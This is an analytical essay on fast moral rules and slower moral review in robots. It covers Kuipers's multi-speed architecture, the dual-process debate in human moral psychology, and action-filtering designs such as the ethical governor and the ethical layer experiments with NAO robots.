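# Fast moral rules and slower moral review in robots

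## Why robots might need moral judgement at more than one speed

Robot ethics combines philosophy and engineering to study how robots should treat people and how designers could build robots that do so. A robot here is any machine that senses its physical surroundings and acts on them, which includes self-driving cars as well as mechanical carers for the elderly. People give a robot its goals and planning methods, but it works out many of the intermediate steps itself, and some of those steps affect whether a person gets hurt. The time it has to choose a step can range from minutes to less than a second.

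In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2018), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed that robots make moral judgements at more than one speed. Stored patterns would produce a quick, fallible response. A slower process would then examine what happened and confirm or revise those patterns. Over still longer periods, the robot would learn new concepts, including virtue and vice, that link what it perceives to its goals, plans and actions. A *fast rule* is a stored pattern that immediately forbids, requires or favours an action when it matches the present situation. *Slow review* is reasoning that confirms or revises such a rule when time allows, usually after the action.

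### A ball in the street

A car is driving down a street when a ball bounces out from between two parked cars. The ball itself can hardly damage the car, but careful drivers brake at once in case a child runs out after it. This example comes from Kuipers, who notes in a later essay, *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), that it is also a well-known question on written driving tests.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. If a ball rolled out from between parked cars and the system took two seconds to estimate the chance of a hidden child, the car would travel about 28 metres before it began to brake. A stored link between seeing such a ball and braking avoids this delay, but it is crude. It would also trigger when an adult has plainly already caught the ball, or when a lorry is so close behind that hard braking is itself dangerous.

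Kuipers uses the ball to draw attention away from what he calls the Deadly Dilemma, the much-discussed puzzle in which a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or crash and harm its passengers. He thinks real instances are extremely rare. Near misses, in which someone avoided a possible serious harm, are far more common, and a robot can learn from them. Looking back, it may find an "upstream" decision point, an earlier moment when a different choice would have prevented the dilemma. His example in the 2022 essay is a road that narrows and loses its shoulders, where the car should slow down before it has seen any hazard.

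This does not fully resolve the dilemma. In an earlier workshop paper, *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), Kuipers is more frank about this and accepts that cars must sometimes use narrow streets where a pedestrian could appear too late for any driver to stop. The car can drive slowly where its view is blocked and respond visibly to signs of people nearby, so that if it still hits someone, the community is more likely to judge the collision unavoidable.

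### What a robot would need morality for

Kuipers's case for moral robots is based on what morality does for people. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, but cooperation leaves each partner open to exploitation by the others. It therefore requires trust, meaning a willingness to accept that vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. Moral norms, along with conventions such as driving on the right, show people how to behave so that others can count on them. Kuipers therefore treats morality as one of the ways a society obtains cooperation, whereas it is more usual to start from morality and treat trust as a by-product of good conduct.

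He sets this against the textbook account of rational choice in AI, on which an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a | e) = Σ P(RESULT(a) = s′ | a, e) × U(s′), summed over the possible results s′

Here *a* is an action, *e* is the available evidence, and U(s′) measures how strongly the agent prefers the result s′. The formula does not require U to be selfish, but Kuipers observes that designers usually set it to the agent's own reward. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can leave both agents worse off. Two prisoners may each testify against the other or stay silent. Each serves one year if both stay silent and three if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves four. Testifying shortens a prisoner's own sentence by a year whatever the partner does, so two selfish maximisers both testify and serve three years each, when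 they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

In 2022 Kuipers modified the Prisoner's Dilemma by adding trustworthiness to the utilities, with a bonus of 1 for staying silent and a penalty of 1 for testifying. Staying silent is then the better choice whatever the partner does. But this result depends on the payoffs, as he concedes in *AI and Society* (2023). In that version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets 0. With the same bonus and penalty, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 points for either cooperating or defecting. In 2018 he had already judged the more sophisticated utility measures then available inadequate for real decisions, partly because they require so much knowledge and computation. Norms require less of both, and they let strangers rely on one another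 without negotiating first.

I have no quarrel to report with the economics of this, but the step from people to robots is shakier.

Kuipers expects society to shut out a robot that cannot live up to its norms. But he also cites an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people trusted a robot in an emergency despite evidence that it was malfunctioning and its advice was bad. People may therefore trust a robot that has not earned it. Kuipers does not claim that cooperation covers all of morality, and the 2023 article adds that a trusting, cooperative society may still treat outsiders badly. A robot that faithfully learned such a society's norms would learn to treat outsiders badly too.

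### Three demands on moral judgement

Norms help only if a robot can apply them, and Kuipers derives his architecture from three difficulties in doing so.

Some moral decisions are urgent. Driving supplies the obvious cases, and the ball is one of them.

The situations are also too complex for simple rules. Kuipers pictures every situation a robot might meet as a point in an enormous space, with a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He compares that boundary to a fractal, a shape whose edge shows more detail the closer one looks. A simple rule can approximate the boundary but never trace it exactly. "Brake for balls" is one such rule, and it gives the wrong answer in the cases of the caught ball and the tailgating lorry.

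Because nobody can write the boundary down in advance, the robot must keep learning from its own experience, from watching others and from being told. Children also start with a few rules from parents and teachers and slowly find out where those rules fail. Robots might have an advantage, since engineers can copy a machine's stored state into a sufficiently similar one, though Kuipers leaves open when such copying would work. He also expects that if many cars share the same ethical knowledge, people will quickly settle how much to trust them, because each car's conduct will be evidence about all the others. Sharing would, however, put any bad rule in every car.

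These demands conflict. Urgent decisions favour simple patterns, but simple patterns are unreliable in complex situations. Learning takes time that an urgent decision does not allow. Kuipers concludes that the work has to be spread over several time scales, which seems right but allows more than one design. A neural network can train for weeks and then classify a complicated street scene in a fraction of a second, so it already works at two speeds without a separate process of moral review. Kuipers wants more than this because the intermediate concepts inside such networks are hard to make explicit, whether for explaining a decision or for tackling a new problem, and because training the networks depends on large, well-labelled sets of examples.

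### Reactive and deliberative control

Roboticists had already faced a simpler conflict between speed and foresight in controlling movement. Reactive control connects sensor readings directly to actions. For example, when a robot's bumper touches a wall, its wheels reverse. The controller keeps little or no model of its surroundings and compares no alternatives, so it responds quickly and in a predictable time. However, it cannot account for anything beyond its sensors, so a purely reactive robot may back away from the same wall repeatedly.

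Deliberative control builds a model of the world, predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, and selects one. It can find a route through a building, but it is slow, and the world may change while it computes. Engineers combine it with reactive control because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. A planner picks the route over seconds or minutes, while reactive loops keep the machine clear of obstacles many times a second.

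In 2016, Kuipers called this combination "a familiar tool in AI and robotics" and applied it to morality, inspired, he wrote, by research on the cognitive science of human morality. The results of slow reasoning would be "compiled" into fast rules, which are patterns that need no further reasoning when used. In the abstract of a plenary lecture, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, he gives a parallel from his earlier work on spatial knowledge, in which a robot uses several representations of the same space, each for the kind of learning, planning or acting that it suits.

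In the 2018 proposal, most of the slow moral reasoning comes after an action and affects the next one, whereas a route planner works before the movement it guides. For example, the car brakes for the ball first and later evaluates whether braking was right.

### Jobs for the ethical theories

To fill in the parts, Kuipers turns to the three main families of ethical theory.

Deontology, or duty-based ethics, judges actions by obligations and prohibitions. Examples include the Ten Commandments and the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Immanuel Kant proposed a general test for duties, which is whether you could will the principle you act on to become a universal law. Computers can store and apply rules efficiently, and people can understand them, so Kuipers uses rules for judgements that must be fast. A general rule can remove forbidden actions before the robot weighs its options,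 leaving a *permitted set*. But rules need exceptions. In his lecture, Kuipers gives the example of a rule against cutting into a human body with a sharp knife, which must still allow surgery.

Consequentialism holds that whether an action is right depends on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, aims at the greatest overall welfare, counting everyone. Critics object that it can favour distant strangers over one's own family and excuse repellent acts for the greater good. Kuipers adds a practical problem. To calculate the best treatment for a patient, medical analysts must first list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient about what matters to them. Then they must test how much the answer changes if their estimates are wrong. A car has no time for such analysis when a ball bounces in front of it. It might do the analysis later,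 when the outcome is known, to decide whether its quick choice was justified, so Kuipers assigns the analysis of consequences to slow review.

Virtue ethics begins with character. Aristotle compared virtues to skills such as carpentry, which people practise until they become automatic. A learner studies examples of good and bad conduct and tries to act more like the good ones. Kuipers matches this with case-based reasoning, an AI technique that chooses an action by finding similar stored cases and adapting the actions taken in them. Each case records a situation, an action, the resulting situation and a moral evaluation. Cases are meant to allow fine distinctions. For example, they could separate a ball with a child behind it from a ball already in an adult's hands, while a rule treats every ball alike.

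Moral theories match the different speeds only loosely. Kuipers expects the robot to retrieve cases quickly as well as rules, and in his scheme a rule is a case with nearly all the detail removed. Cases range from a vivid memory of one killing, through the story of Cain and Abel, to the commandment against killing. A more abstract case matches more situations but is worse at separating right from wrong among them. For the robot, the philosophical disagreement between the two theories therefore becomes largely a question of how much detail to store.

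Philosophers usually regard the three theories as rivals, since each offers its own account of what makes an action right. Kuipers instead compares them to the blind men in the fable, who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for the whole. He can combine the theories because he uses them as methods of computation, but his combination favours one of them. In the lecture abstract, he openly takes the consequentialist view that morality is for the welfare of society. He treats rules, cases and even utility calculations as heuristics that workably approximate a calculation no individual could complete, and a follower of Kant would hardly accept duties as approximations of that kind.

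People who work on robots also disagree about how robots should make moral decisions. Kuipers reports that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen found purely top-down approaches either too simple to fit human moral intuitions or too computationally demanding, and saw virtue ethics as a promising mixture of general principle and learned detail. Scheutz and Arnold instead want a robot's decisions to follow an explicit computation that others can track, grounded in deontology and utilitarianism. Kuipers replies that they underrate the complexity of the world and the need to learn useful abstractions from it. He argues from what robots will face and offers no comparison of working systems that could settle the dispute.

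### From the first second to social change

Kuipers puts the processes in order of speed in 2018 but gives them no durations. Applied to the ball, they run as follows.

| Time scale | What the robot or society does | In the ball example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | The robot retrieves similar cases or rules, adapts an action and performs it | The car brakes |
| Review of the result | The robot evaluates the outcome, stores a new case, explains its choice and takes in feedback | The car records that no child appeared and that a lorry behind nearly hit it |
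| Abstraction, much slower | The robot condenses clusters of similar cases into rules and learns new concepts | The car learns that anything a child might chase calls for caution, and that traffic behind affects how hard to brake |
| Social change, far slower still | Examples and explanations spread until a society's shared view shifts | Drivers and lawmakers come to expect lower speeds beside parked cars |

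Explanation belongs mostly to the second row but also affects the fourth. When a robot explains a decision, the listener can correct the robot, learn from it or learn from its bad example, and Kuipers thinks that enough such exchanges can change what a whole society accepts. The 2016 paper roughly estimates that moral learning and development take years to decades, and that the moral evolution of a society takes decades to centuries.

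Between 2016 and 2018 Kuipers also changed the purpose of slow reasoning. The earlier design borrowed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's idea that reasoning seldom changes a quick reaction and mainly justifies it to other people, so correction had to come mostly from the responses of others. In the 2018 version, the robot's slower process may confirm or revise the fast rule. A robot that reviews its own rules can fix a faulty one without waiting for anyone to complain, but it can also make a good one worse if the review is less reliable than the rule.

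### How far the proposal got

The architecture is a research sketch. Kuipers describes no program that runs it and no experiment that tests it, and he calls its way of representing moral knowledge a "high-level sketch". The whole design depends on solving several problems he lists as open. He asks whether descriptions of the situation before and after an action are enough to capture what was morally significant about it, and whether a machine can compute the evaluation at all. He also asks how a robot could learn a category such as "non-combatant" or "self-defence" when a correct judgement depends on it. The central engineering question, which concrete architectures with several time scales would be useful, was also still open when he published. His statement that the advances in perception and knowledge representation a car would need for cases like the ball are "entirely feasible" was a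 forecast.

His later papers on trust and cooperation did not develop the architecture. The 2022 essay outlines the three ethical theories again and pairs virtue ethics with cases and deontology with rules, but its subject is how trust supports a society and how badly chosen models of a decision can erode it. In 2018 the car was to discover upstream decision points by reflecting on its near misses, but in 2022 Kuipers makes an educator or algorithm designer responsible for anticipating the problem and ensuring that the driver, human or machine, can recognise the decision point early enough. The 2023 article has no multi-speed design either. It compares trusting the decisions of present AI systems to trusting a climbing rope, which is either reliable or not by a single fixed criterion.

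His teaching doesn't point to a later version either. Kuipers's course list for winter 2026, *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*, includes papers of his own from 2012, 2020, 2022 and 2023, but not the 2018 article. He has kept the underlying conviction, though. *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile for Swarthmore College's magazine, was written about three years after the release of ChatGPT and reports his view that ethical AI will need some combination of the three schools, with trust and cooperation as the key. Somebody must also label the moral cases a robot learns from, and the profile notes that this is difficult. People readily agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, but it is much harder to get them to agree on whether an action was right in the situation where someone took it.

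## The evidence from human moral psychology

Kuipers took the division between quick and slow moral judgement from research on how people tell right from wrong. He set out his design in two 2016 papers, *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* and *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, and both introduce the robot's rapid response with the phrase "as in humans". He relied mainly on two American psychologists, Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt. Greene explains many moral judgements as a contest between emotion and calculation. Haidt thinks people reason mostly to defend judgements they have already made. Both think a quick response comes first, but they disagree about what slow reasoning does, so a robot that copied Greene's theory would work differently from one that copied Haidt's.

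### Greene's dual-process theory

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) begins with two puzzles from philosophy. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

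Psychologists call Greene's explanation the *dual-process theory* of moral judgement. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a quick, automatic emotional response against doing it. A slower process weighs the consequences, and if it favours pushing, the person has to override the emotion. The switch arouses much less emotion, so people who weigh the consequences there have little to override. Later brain scans supported the idea of an override. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004) reported that regions linked to abstract reasoning and cognitive control are involved when people resolve difficult dilemmas of the footbridge kind.

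Researchers in this field call the refusal to push "deontological" and the choice to save the larger number "utilitarian". The labels describe only the answer, so they apply even if the person who refuses has no duty in mind or the person who would push isn't a utilitarian about anything else.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) gives reasoning a smaller role in moral judgment. In one story it discusses, a brother and sister, both college students, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately say that the pair did wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many finally say that they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt calls this state moral dumbfounding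 and compares people in it to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the truth.

His *social intuitionist model* has six numbered links. Suppose Anna sees a driver speed past a school and later talks to Ben about it.

1. **Intuitive judgement.** Anna feels at once that the driver did wrong, and this feeling produces her judgement.
2. **Post hoc reasoning.** She then looks for reasons to support the judgement.
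3. **Reasoned persuasion.** She tells Ben her reasons, which may change his intuition about the driver.
4. **Social persuasion.** Ben's intuition may also shift simply because he learns what Anna thinks, without hearing any reasons.
5. **Reasoned judgement.** Occasionally Anna reasons her way to a conclusion that goes against her own intuition, usually when the intuition is weak.
6. **Private reflection.** As she thinks about the case, a new intuition may occur to her. She might picture the driver rushing an injured child to hospital. She then follows the stronger intuition or uses a principle to decide between them.

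Haidt expects reasoned judgement and private reflection to be less common than the other four processes in his model. He thinks people change their moral views mainly through the influence of other people. He offered the model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact, because much of his evidence came from research outside moral judgement. His examples also favour the model, because people can find few good reasons for their judgements about a harmless taboo. A driver who brakes or fails to brake, by contrast, can usually point to somebody who might have been hurt.

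In later work, Haidt proposed that quick moral responses have six foundations: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation and liberty/oppression. He regards each as an evolved module whose range of triggers has broadened. The care/harm module, for example, first responded to the distress of one's own child and now also responds to threats to other people's children and to cute animals.

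In 2016 Kuipers adopted the six moral foundations as the starting content of the robot's fast rules. A rule would fire when its pattern matched the scene. Until the robot had learned how to respond, it could use the closeness of the match as a reward signal. Kuipers left open why there should be exactly these six foundations.

### A machine that corrects and a machine that explains

Suppose a car brakes for a ball and the lorry behind nearly hits it. If the car made moral judgments the way Greene thinks people do, a slower process would compare the danger to a possible child with the danger from the lorry, and could soften the braking if it finished in time. If the car worked the way Haidt thinks people do, it would brake and then come up with reasons for having braked. Its rule would change mainly because passengers, engineers or other drivers objected.

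These machines can fail in different ways. A correcting machine will override good rules if its calculations are poor. An explaining machine may persuade people to trust a faulty rule if it builds the best available case for whatever the rule did, as Haidt's lawyer would. Its designers would have to make sure that each explanation gave the actual cause of the action and not just a respectable one.

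The 2016 design follows Haidt on this point. In both papers Kuipers wrote that reflection is "focused more on constructing a justification than on revising the reaction". In 2018 he let slow review revise the rules too. This was partly a change of emphasis, because he had already expected the results of deliberation to become fast rules. But the 2018 design has a single robot do this work for itself, while in 2016 he placed most of the deliberation in whole communities, where it could take decades or longer. His examples were the near-universal rejection of slavery after millennia of acceptance and the more recent shift in many societies over same-sex marriage.

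The robot in the later version reviews its action after it has acted, whereas Greene's slow process competes with the emotional response before the person has decided. The later version may still look like a move from Haidt to Greene, because its slow process now weighs consequences.

Fine (2006), a critic of Haidt, offers a closer human parallel. *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement, and that some automatic judgements may come from earlier moral reasoning that has become habitual. A person who once thought hard about drink-driving may now refuse a lift from someone who has been drinking without having to think about it. If Fine is right, people do something like what Kuipers wants from the robot. The best test of the parallel would be whether reasoning today changes intuitions next month, but most of the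 experiments on Greene's theory measure what people decide within a single session.

### What the brain scans recorded

Greene and four colleagues ran two experiments in 2001. In each, nine undergraduates in a brain scanner judged whether the proposed action was appropriate in 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Two coders sorted the rest, counting a dilemma as "personal" if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and did not merely redirect an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal by this definition, and the switch case is impersonal. Greene called the distinction a useful "first cut".

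While participants considered personal dilemmas, the scans showed more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment largely reproduced this pattern, and Greene also timed the answers. Participants took longer to call a personal violation appropriate than inappropriate, as he had predicted they would if they had to overcome an emotion first. The difference was statistically significant (t = 4.53), and he found no significant difference for the other two kinds of dilemma. He gave no standardised effect size, and nine people are too few to estimate one with much precision.

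People who approved of the push may have been slow simply because their answer was unusual. To test this explanation, Greene added personal dilemmas in which most people accept the harm, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would bring enemy soldiers to kill everyone in hiding. Approvals in these cases were still slower than the typical refusals to push the stranger.

The result depended on which dilemmas were included. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, describe a 2009 reanalysis in which McGuire and colleagues removed the "poorly endorsed" items from Greene's data, and the key difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas disappeared. If almost everyone rejects an action as plainly outrageous, those quick refusals lower the average time for "inappropriate" answers without anyone having to overcome an initial reaction.

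Kuipers also cited the 2001 study as showing that emotional areas become active quickly and deliberative areas more slowly, but the study did not measure this. Greene recorded activity over a window of about 16 seconds around each answer and compared it across types of dilemma. He did not report the order in which areas became active within a judgement.

### Limiting the time to think

Researchers can test the theory more directly by making it harder for participants to deliberate. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) reviews the usual methods. One is time pressure, where participants must answer before a deadline. Another is cognitive load, where they answer while doing another task, such as remembering a string of digits, which leaves less working memory for reasoning. If people need slow reasoning to reach utilitarian answers, both methods should make those answers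 less common.

Each method has problems. Participants can start reasoning while they read the instructions, before the clock starts. Some miss the deadline. Excluding them may make the sample unrepresentative, but including them means that some "hurried" answers were not hurried. In trolley problems, the utilitarian answer usually requires action, so a hurried person who just prefers to do nothing will appear to have a deontological intuition.

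The deadlines are also long by the standards of driving. Capraro gives a typical limit of five to ten seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 70 to 140 metres. Greene's participants had up to 46 seconds to read each dilemma and respond. Even clear results from such experiments would reveal little about judgements a driver makes in half a second.

In two-response experiments, each participant gives a quick first answer and then, after time to think, a final one, so researchers don't have to compare hurried people with unhurried ones. *The Intuitive Greater Good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reported four studies that used this method on moral dilemmas. Participants whose final answer was utilitarian had usually given that answer the first time. The corrective version of the theory, in which deliberation corrects emotion, predicts that they would mostly have begun with a deontological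 answer, and Bago and De Neys concluded that it needs revision.

In three studies reported in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found evidence that people who choose the deontological answer still notice the case for the utilitarian one without deliberating. Other researchers cite Baron and Gürçay's 2017 meta-analysis of response times as evidence that utilitarian answers are not slower. These findings make it hard to treat a utilitarian judgement as a sign of slow thought.

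The findings fit better with a newer family of theories that Capraro calls "dual process 2.0". In these theories, two intuitions arise at about the same time, and deliberation matters most when they are similarly strong. The theories still distinguish fast from slow thinking, but either kind of thinking can produce either moral answer.

Extra reflection does not always push people in the same direction. Paxton and colleagues found in 2012 that participants gave more utilitarian answers after solving a set of reasoning problems, which supports Greene. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that when participants thought about reasons for their choices, they became more sensitive to moral norms and no more sensitive to consequences. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because solving puzzles and thinking of reasons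 are different activities. They suggest that the effect of reflection depends on what people reflect on.

### One process or two

Christensen and Gomila want to drop the idea of two processes altogether. They and their colleagues had built a set of dilemmas that controlled for factors that varied haphazardly in Greene's. These factors included whether the harm was intended, whether it was avoidable and whether the person causing it would benefit. Participants rated each action from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it").

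Participants answered quickly at both ends of the scale and most slowly around the middle, for personal and impersonal dilemmas alike, and Greene's interaction between personal harm and type of answer did not appear. Christensen and Gomila infer that response time reflects how much conflict a person feels, and that this conflict sets off moral reasoning. They also cite an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues (2012) in which disgust made participants' judgements more deontological and anger made them more utilitarian, so emotion can favour either answer.

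This is strong evidence against pairing deontology with speed and utilitarianism with slowness, but weaker evidence for a single process, because two intuitions that arise together would produce the same curve, with quick answers when one is much stronger and slow answers when they are evenly matched. Another finding from the same research partly supports Greene, since participants' judgements were more deontological the more emotionally arousing they found a dilemma.

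Christensen and Gomila's alternative also relies on some speculation. In a well-known experiment, people memorising seven digits tended to choose chocolate cake over fruit salad, while those memorising two digits tended to choose the salad. The usual explanation is that the harder task weakened deliberate control. They propose instead that it increased the body's need for glucose. They support this with general studies of glucose and mental effort, but cite no measurements from the people who chose the cake.

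In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that De Neys has made a compelling case that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds that the dilemmas involve distinct processes, which produce conflicting emotional and rational responses, and he regards studies of brain damage as the best evidence. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, judged personal and impersonal dilemmas in the same way and mostly approved of harm that served the greater good.

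The patient results are harder to explain away than the response times, because damage to a particular brain area changed the patients' judgements in the direction Greene's theory predicts. Christensen and Gomila mention the study but do not explain it separately. But someone who defends a single-process account could say that the patients had lost one of the inputs to that process. The finding supports a distinct role for emotion but does not settle how many processes there are. It also does not restore the claim about speed, which Kuipers needed from the theory.

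Kuipers had a different objection to the evidence from trolley problems. He suspected that people who are asked what someone "should" do also consider how others would respond if such conduct became accepted. If surgeons could kill a sedated patient to give his organs to five others, many people would stop coming for routine examinations, and more might die of undetected cancer. If he is right, quickly refusing to sacrifice one person may lead to better results than one would expect from comparing five lives with one. He did not test this conjecture.

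### What a robot designer can still use

None of this refutes the engineering argument. A car that calculates the chance of a hidden child before braking will still brake too late, however many processes people use to make moral judgements. By 2018 Kuipers based his case mainly on the demands of a robot's environment. He still hoped psychology would provide insights, but his 40 references include nothing by Greene or Haidt, and he no longer mentions the six foundations.

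He can no longer cite people as proof that the design works. In 2016 the comparison with people made an untested design more plausible, because evolution appeared to have produced something similar. If people do not correct quick duties with slow calculations, a robot that does so is a new kind of moral agent, and evidence that the design works has to come from building and testing such robots.

Even a successful theory of human judgement would have given limited support to this robot design. Greene and Haidt both said that they were describing how people judge, not how they ought to. Haidt added that people who follow their moral intuitions often get poor or even disastrous results in public policy and public health. De Neys (2020) warns in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* against the opposite mistake of assuming that slow thinking is correct by definition. A philosopher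 such as R. M. Hare, who also distinguished two levels of moral thinking, has to defend the higher level by argument. A designer who lets slow review rewrite a rule likewise needs grounds for trusting the review.

The experiments suggest one change to the design. If people can quickly see both that an act is forbidden and that it would save lives, there is little reason to limit a robot's fast responses to prohibitions. The robot could also store simple patterns about consequences, such as "hard braking endangers a vehicle close behind". That pattern would conflict with "brake for balls" when a ball appears in front of the car and a lorry is close behind it. Christensen and Gomila think that people start to reason when they feel such a conflict, and a robot could use it as a cue to deliberate. In this case, though, the car has no time to deliberate, so it would still need a stored answer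 to how hard it should brake.

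## How fast moral rules recognise a situation and limit action

A car can use a stored answer about how hard to brake only if it can detect that the answer applies. When a ball rolls into the street, the car has to turn camera images into a description of the street and find the rules that fit it. Then it has to discard the actions those rules forbid and choose one of the rest. Engineers have had far more success with discarding and choosing actions than with turning images into descriptions.

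### From a camera image to an action

Cameras and laser scanners give a car brightness values and distances. Perception software turns these into a description such as "round object, 20 centimetres wide, entering the lane from between parked cars, pavement on the left partly hidden". In 2016 Kuipers wanted this description to be symbolic and to represent change. For example, he sketched harm as two episodes with the same agent and patient, in which the patient is first satisfied and then needy. The robot compares its description with the pattern stored in each fast rule, so if the software leaves out the parked cars, no rule about parked cars can apply.

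Let S be the situation as the robot has described it and A(S) the actions it could perform there. Let F_r(S) be the actions that rule r forbids in S, which is an empty set if the rule's pattern does not match. The permitted set is then

P(S) = { a ∈ A(S) : a ∉ F_r(S) for every rule r }

The robot performs the action in P(S) with the highest task value, a number that measures how well the action serves the current task. A rule that requires an action fits the same definition because it forbids every other action.

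In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, reaches almost the same definition by modifying a simpler robot. The robot starts with the instruction "in situation S, do A". The designer adds a list of impermissible actions, and the robot does not do A if it is on the list. But the robot may then do nothing, which is sometimes also wrong. The designer therefore has to treat inaction as another action that a rule can forbid, and have the robot choose the best action still permitted.

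Suppose the car with the ball in front of it has four possible actions and two fast rules. Rule 1 applies when something a child might chase comes out of a hidden place, and forbids the car from keeping the same speed. Rule 2 applies when there may be people on the pavement, and forbids the car from driving onto it. The task values in this invented example measure how soon the passengers will arrive.

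| Action | Task value | Forbidden by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | Rule 1 | Removed |
| Swerve onto the pavement | 7 | Rule 2 | Removed |
| Slow | 6 | Neither rule | Permitted and chosen |
| Stop | 1 | Neither rule | Permitted |

The permitted set is {slow, stop}, and the car slows because slowing scores 6 and stopping scores 1. With no rules, it would have continued. With Rule 1 alone, it would have driven onto the pavement, which scores 7. A prohibition that is sensible by itself can therefore lead a robot to do something worse, so whoever writes one has to check what the robot will do instead.

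The rules also did not make the car choose its safest action. They removed two actions, and the car then chose between the other two by the passengers' arrival time. A designer who wants the car to stop has to add another rule or include the risk to a child in the values. Scheutz gives a starker case, in which a robot finds a badly wounded person. The robot might carry the person to hospital under one set of costs, but only call for help and wait under another set that gives carrying a high energy cost, even if the moral costs are the same in both. He thinks that no energy cost should decide such a choice, and he leaves open how a robot should combine moral costs with ordinary ones.

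### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an early version of this kind of filter for military robots. Their prototype, described in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009), restricts lethal force to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The rest of the robot's software proposes an action, and the governor checks it just before it reaches the motors and weapons.

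The governor uses constraints written in logic. One prohibits attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. The governor permits a lethal action only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, such as an order for the current mission. Otherwise it suppresses the action and reports to the planning software which constraint failed, and the robot continues its mission. If the governor permits the action, another component searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would neutralise the target with the least destruction.

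The prototype ran in a simulator, and its design assumed that a perception system would supply each target's class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. The governor compared that certainty with a threshold fixed before the mission. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption, but believed it would eventually be possible.

The governor has one great advantage over a car because it can always refuse to fire. As long as holding fire is acceptable, the governor has at least one permitted action. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, extend the need for moral enforcement to eldercare and robot nannies, and Arkin mentioned an "intervening" governor for health care in a Robohub interview. But a nursing robot that refuses to act may leave someone lying on the floor, so its designer cannot treat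 refusal as the safe default.

### The ethical layer and its four experiments

A robot can also check an action by predicting its result. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added what they call an ethical layer to an ordinary robot controller. The controller sends this layer a handful of possible actions. For each one, the layer simulates the robot, the person and their surroundings, and gives the predicted result a single score. If the best action scores clearly better than the next best, the layer makes the robot switch to it.

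They tried it on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO standing in for the human. The two robots walked around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres that contained two tables, A and B, one of which the researchers had designated as dangerous. The layer calculated the human's safety as

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance in metres between the human and the dangerous table. This gives about 0.08 at the table itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If an action left the human's safety at 0.75 or lower, that number became the action's whole score. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it had obeyed any order, and obedience counted for more. Vanderelst and Winfield chose this scoring to reproduce Asimov's Three Laws, in which a robot protects people first, then obeys them, then protects itself. They used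 the laws as a convenient test and claimed no special status for them.

In the first experiment, the robot set off for table B, which was dangerous. Nobody had given it an order and the human stood still, so the layer redirected it to table A. The second experiment added an order from the human to go to B, and the robot went despite the danger. In the third, A was the dangerous table and the human was walking towards it, so the robot left its own route and got in the way. A second robot played the human, and both robots stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other. This halted the human, although it brought the first robot closer to the danger than the human was. The fourth experiment repeated the third with an order to go to B, which the robot carried out only after it had stopped the human.

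Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code throughout and changed only the goals and which table was dangerous. The experiments show that a physical robot can act on a fixed set of priorities, including disobeying an order to protect someone. They do not test whether it can recognise danger, because the researchers had told it which table was dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets, and the model of the human assumed that people walk in straight lines. The "human" moved at about three centimetres a second, so a layer that ran roughly once a second could keep up, but it would be too slow on a road.

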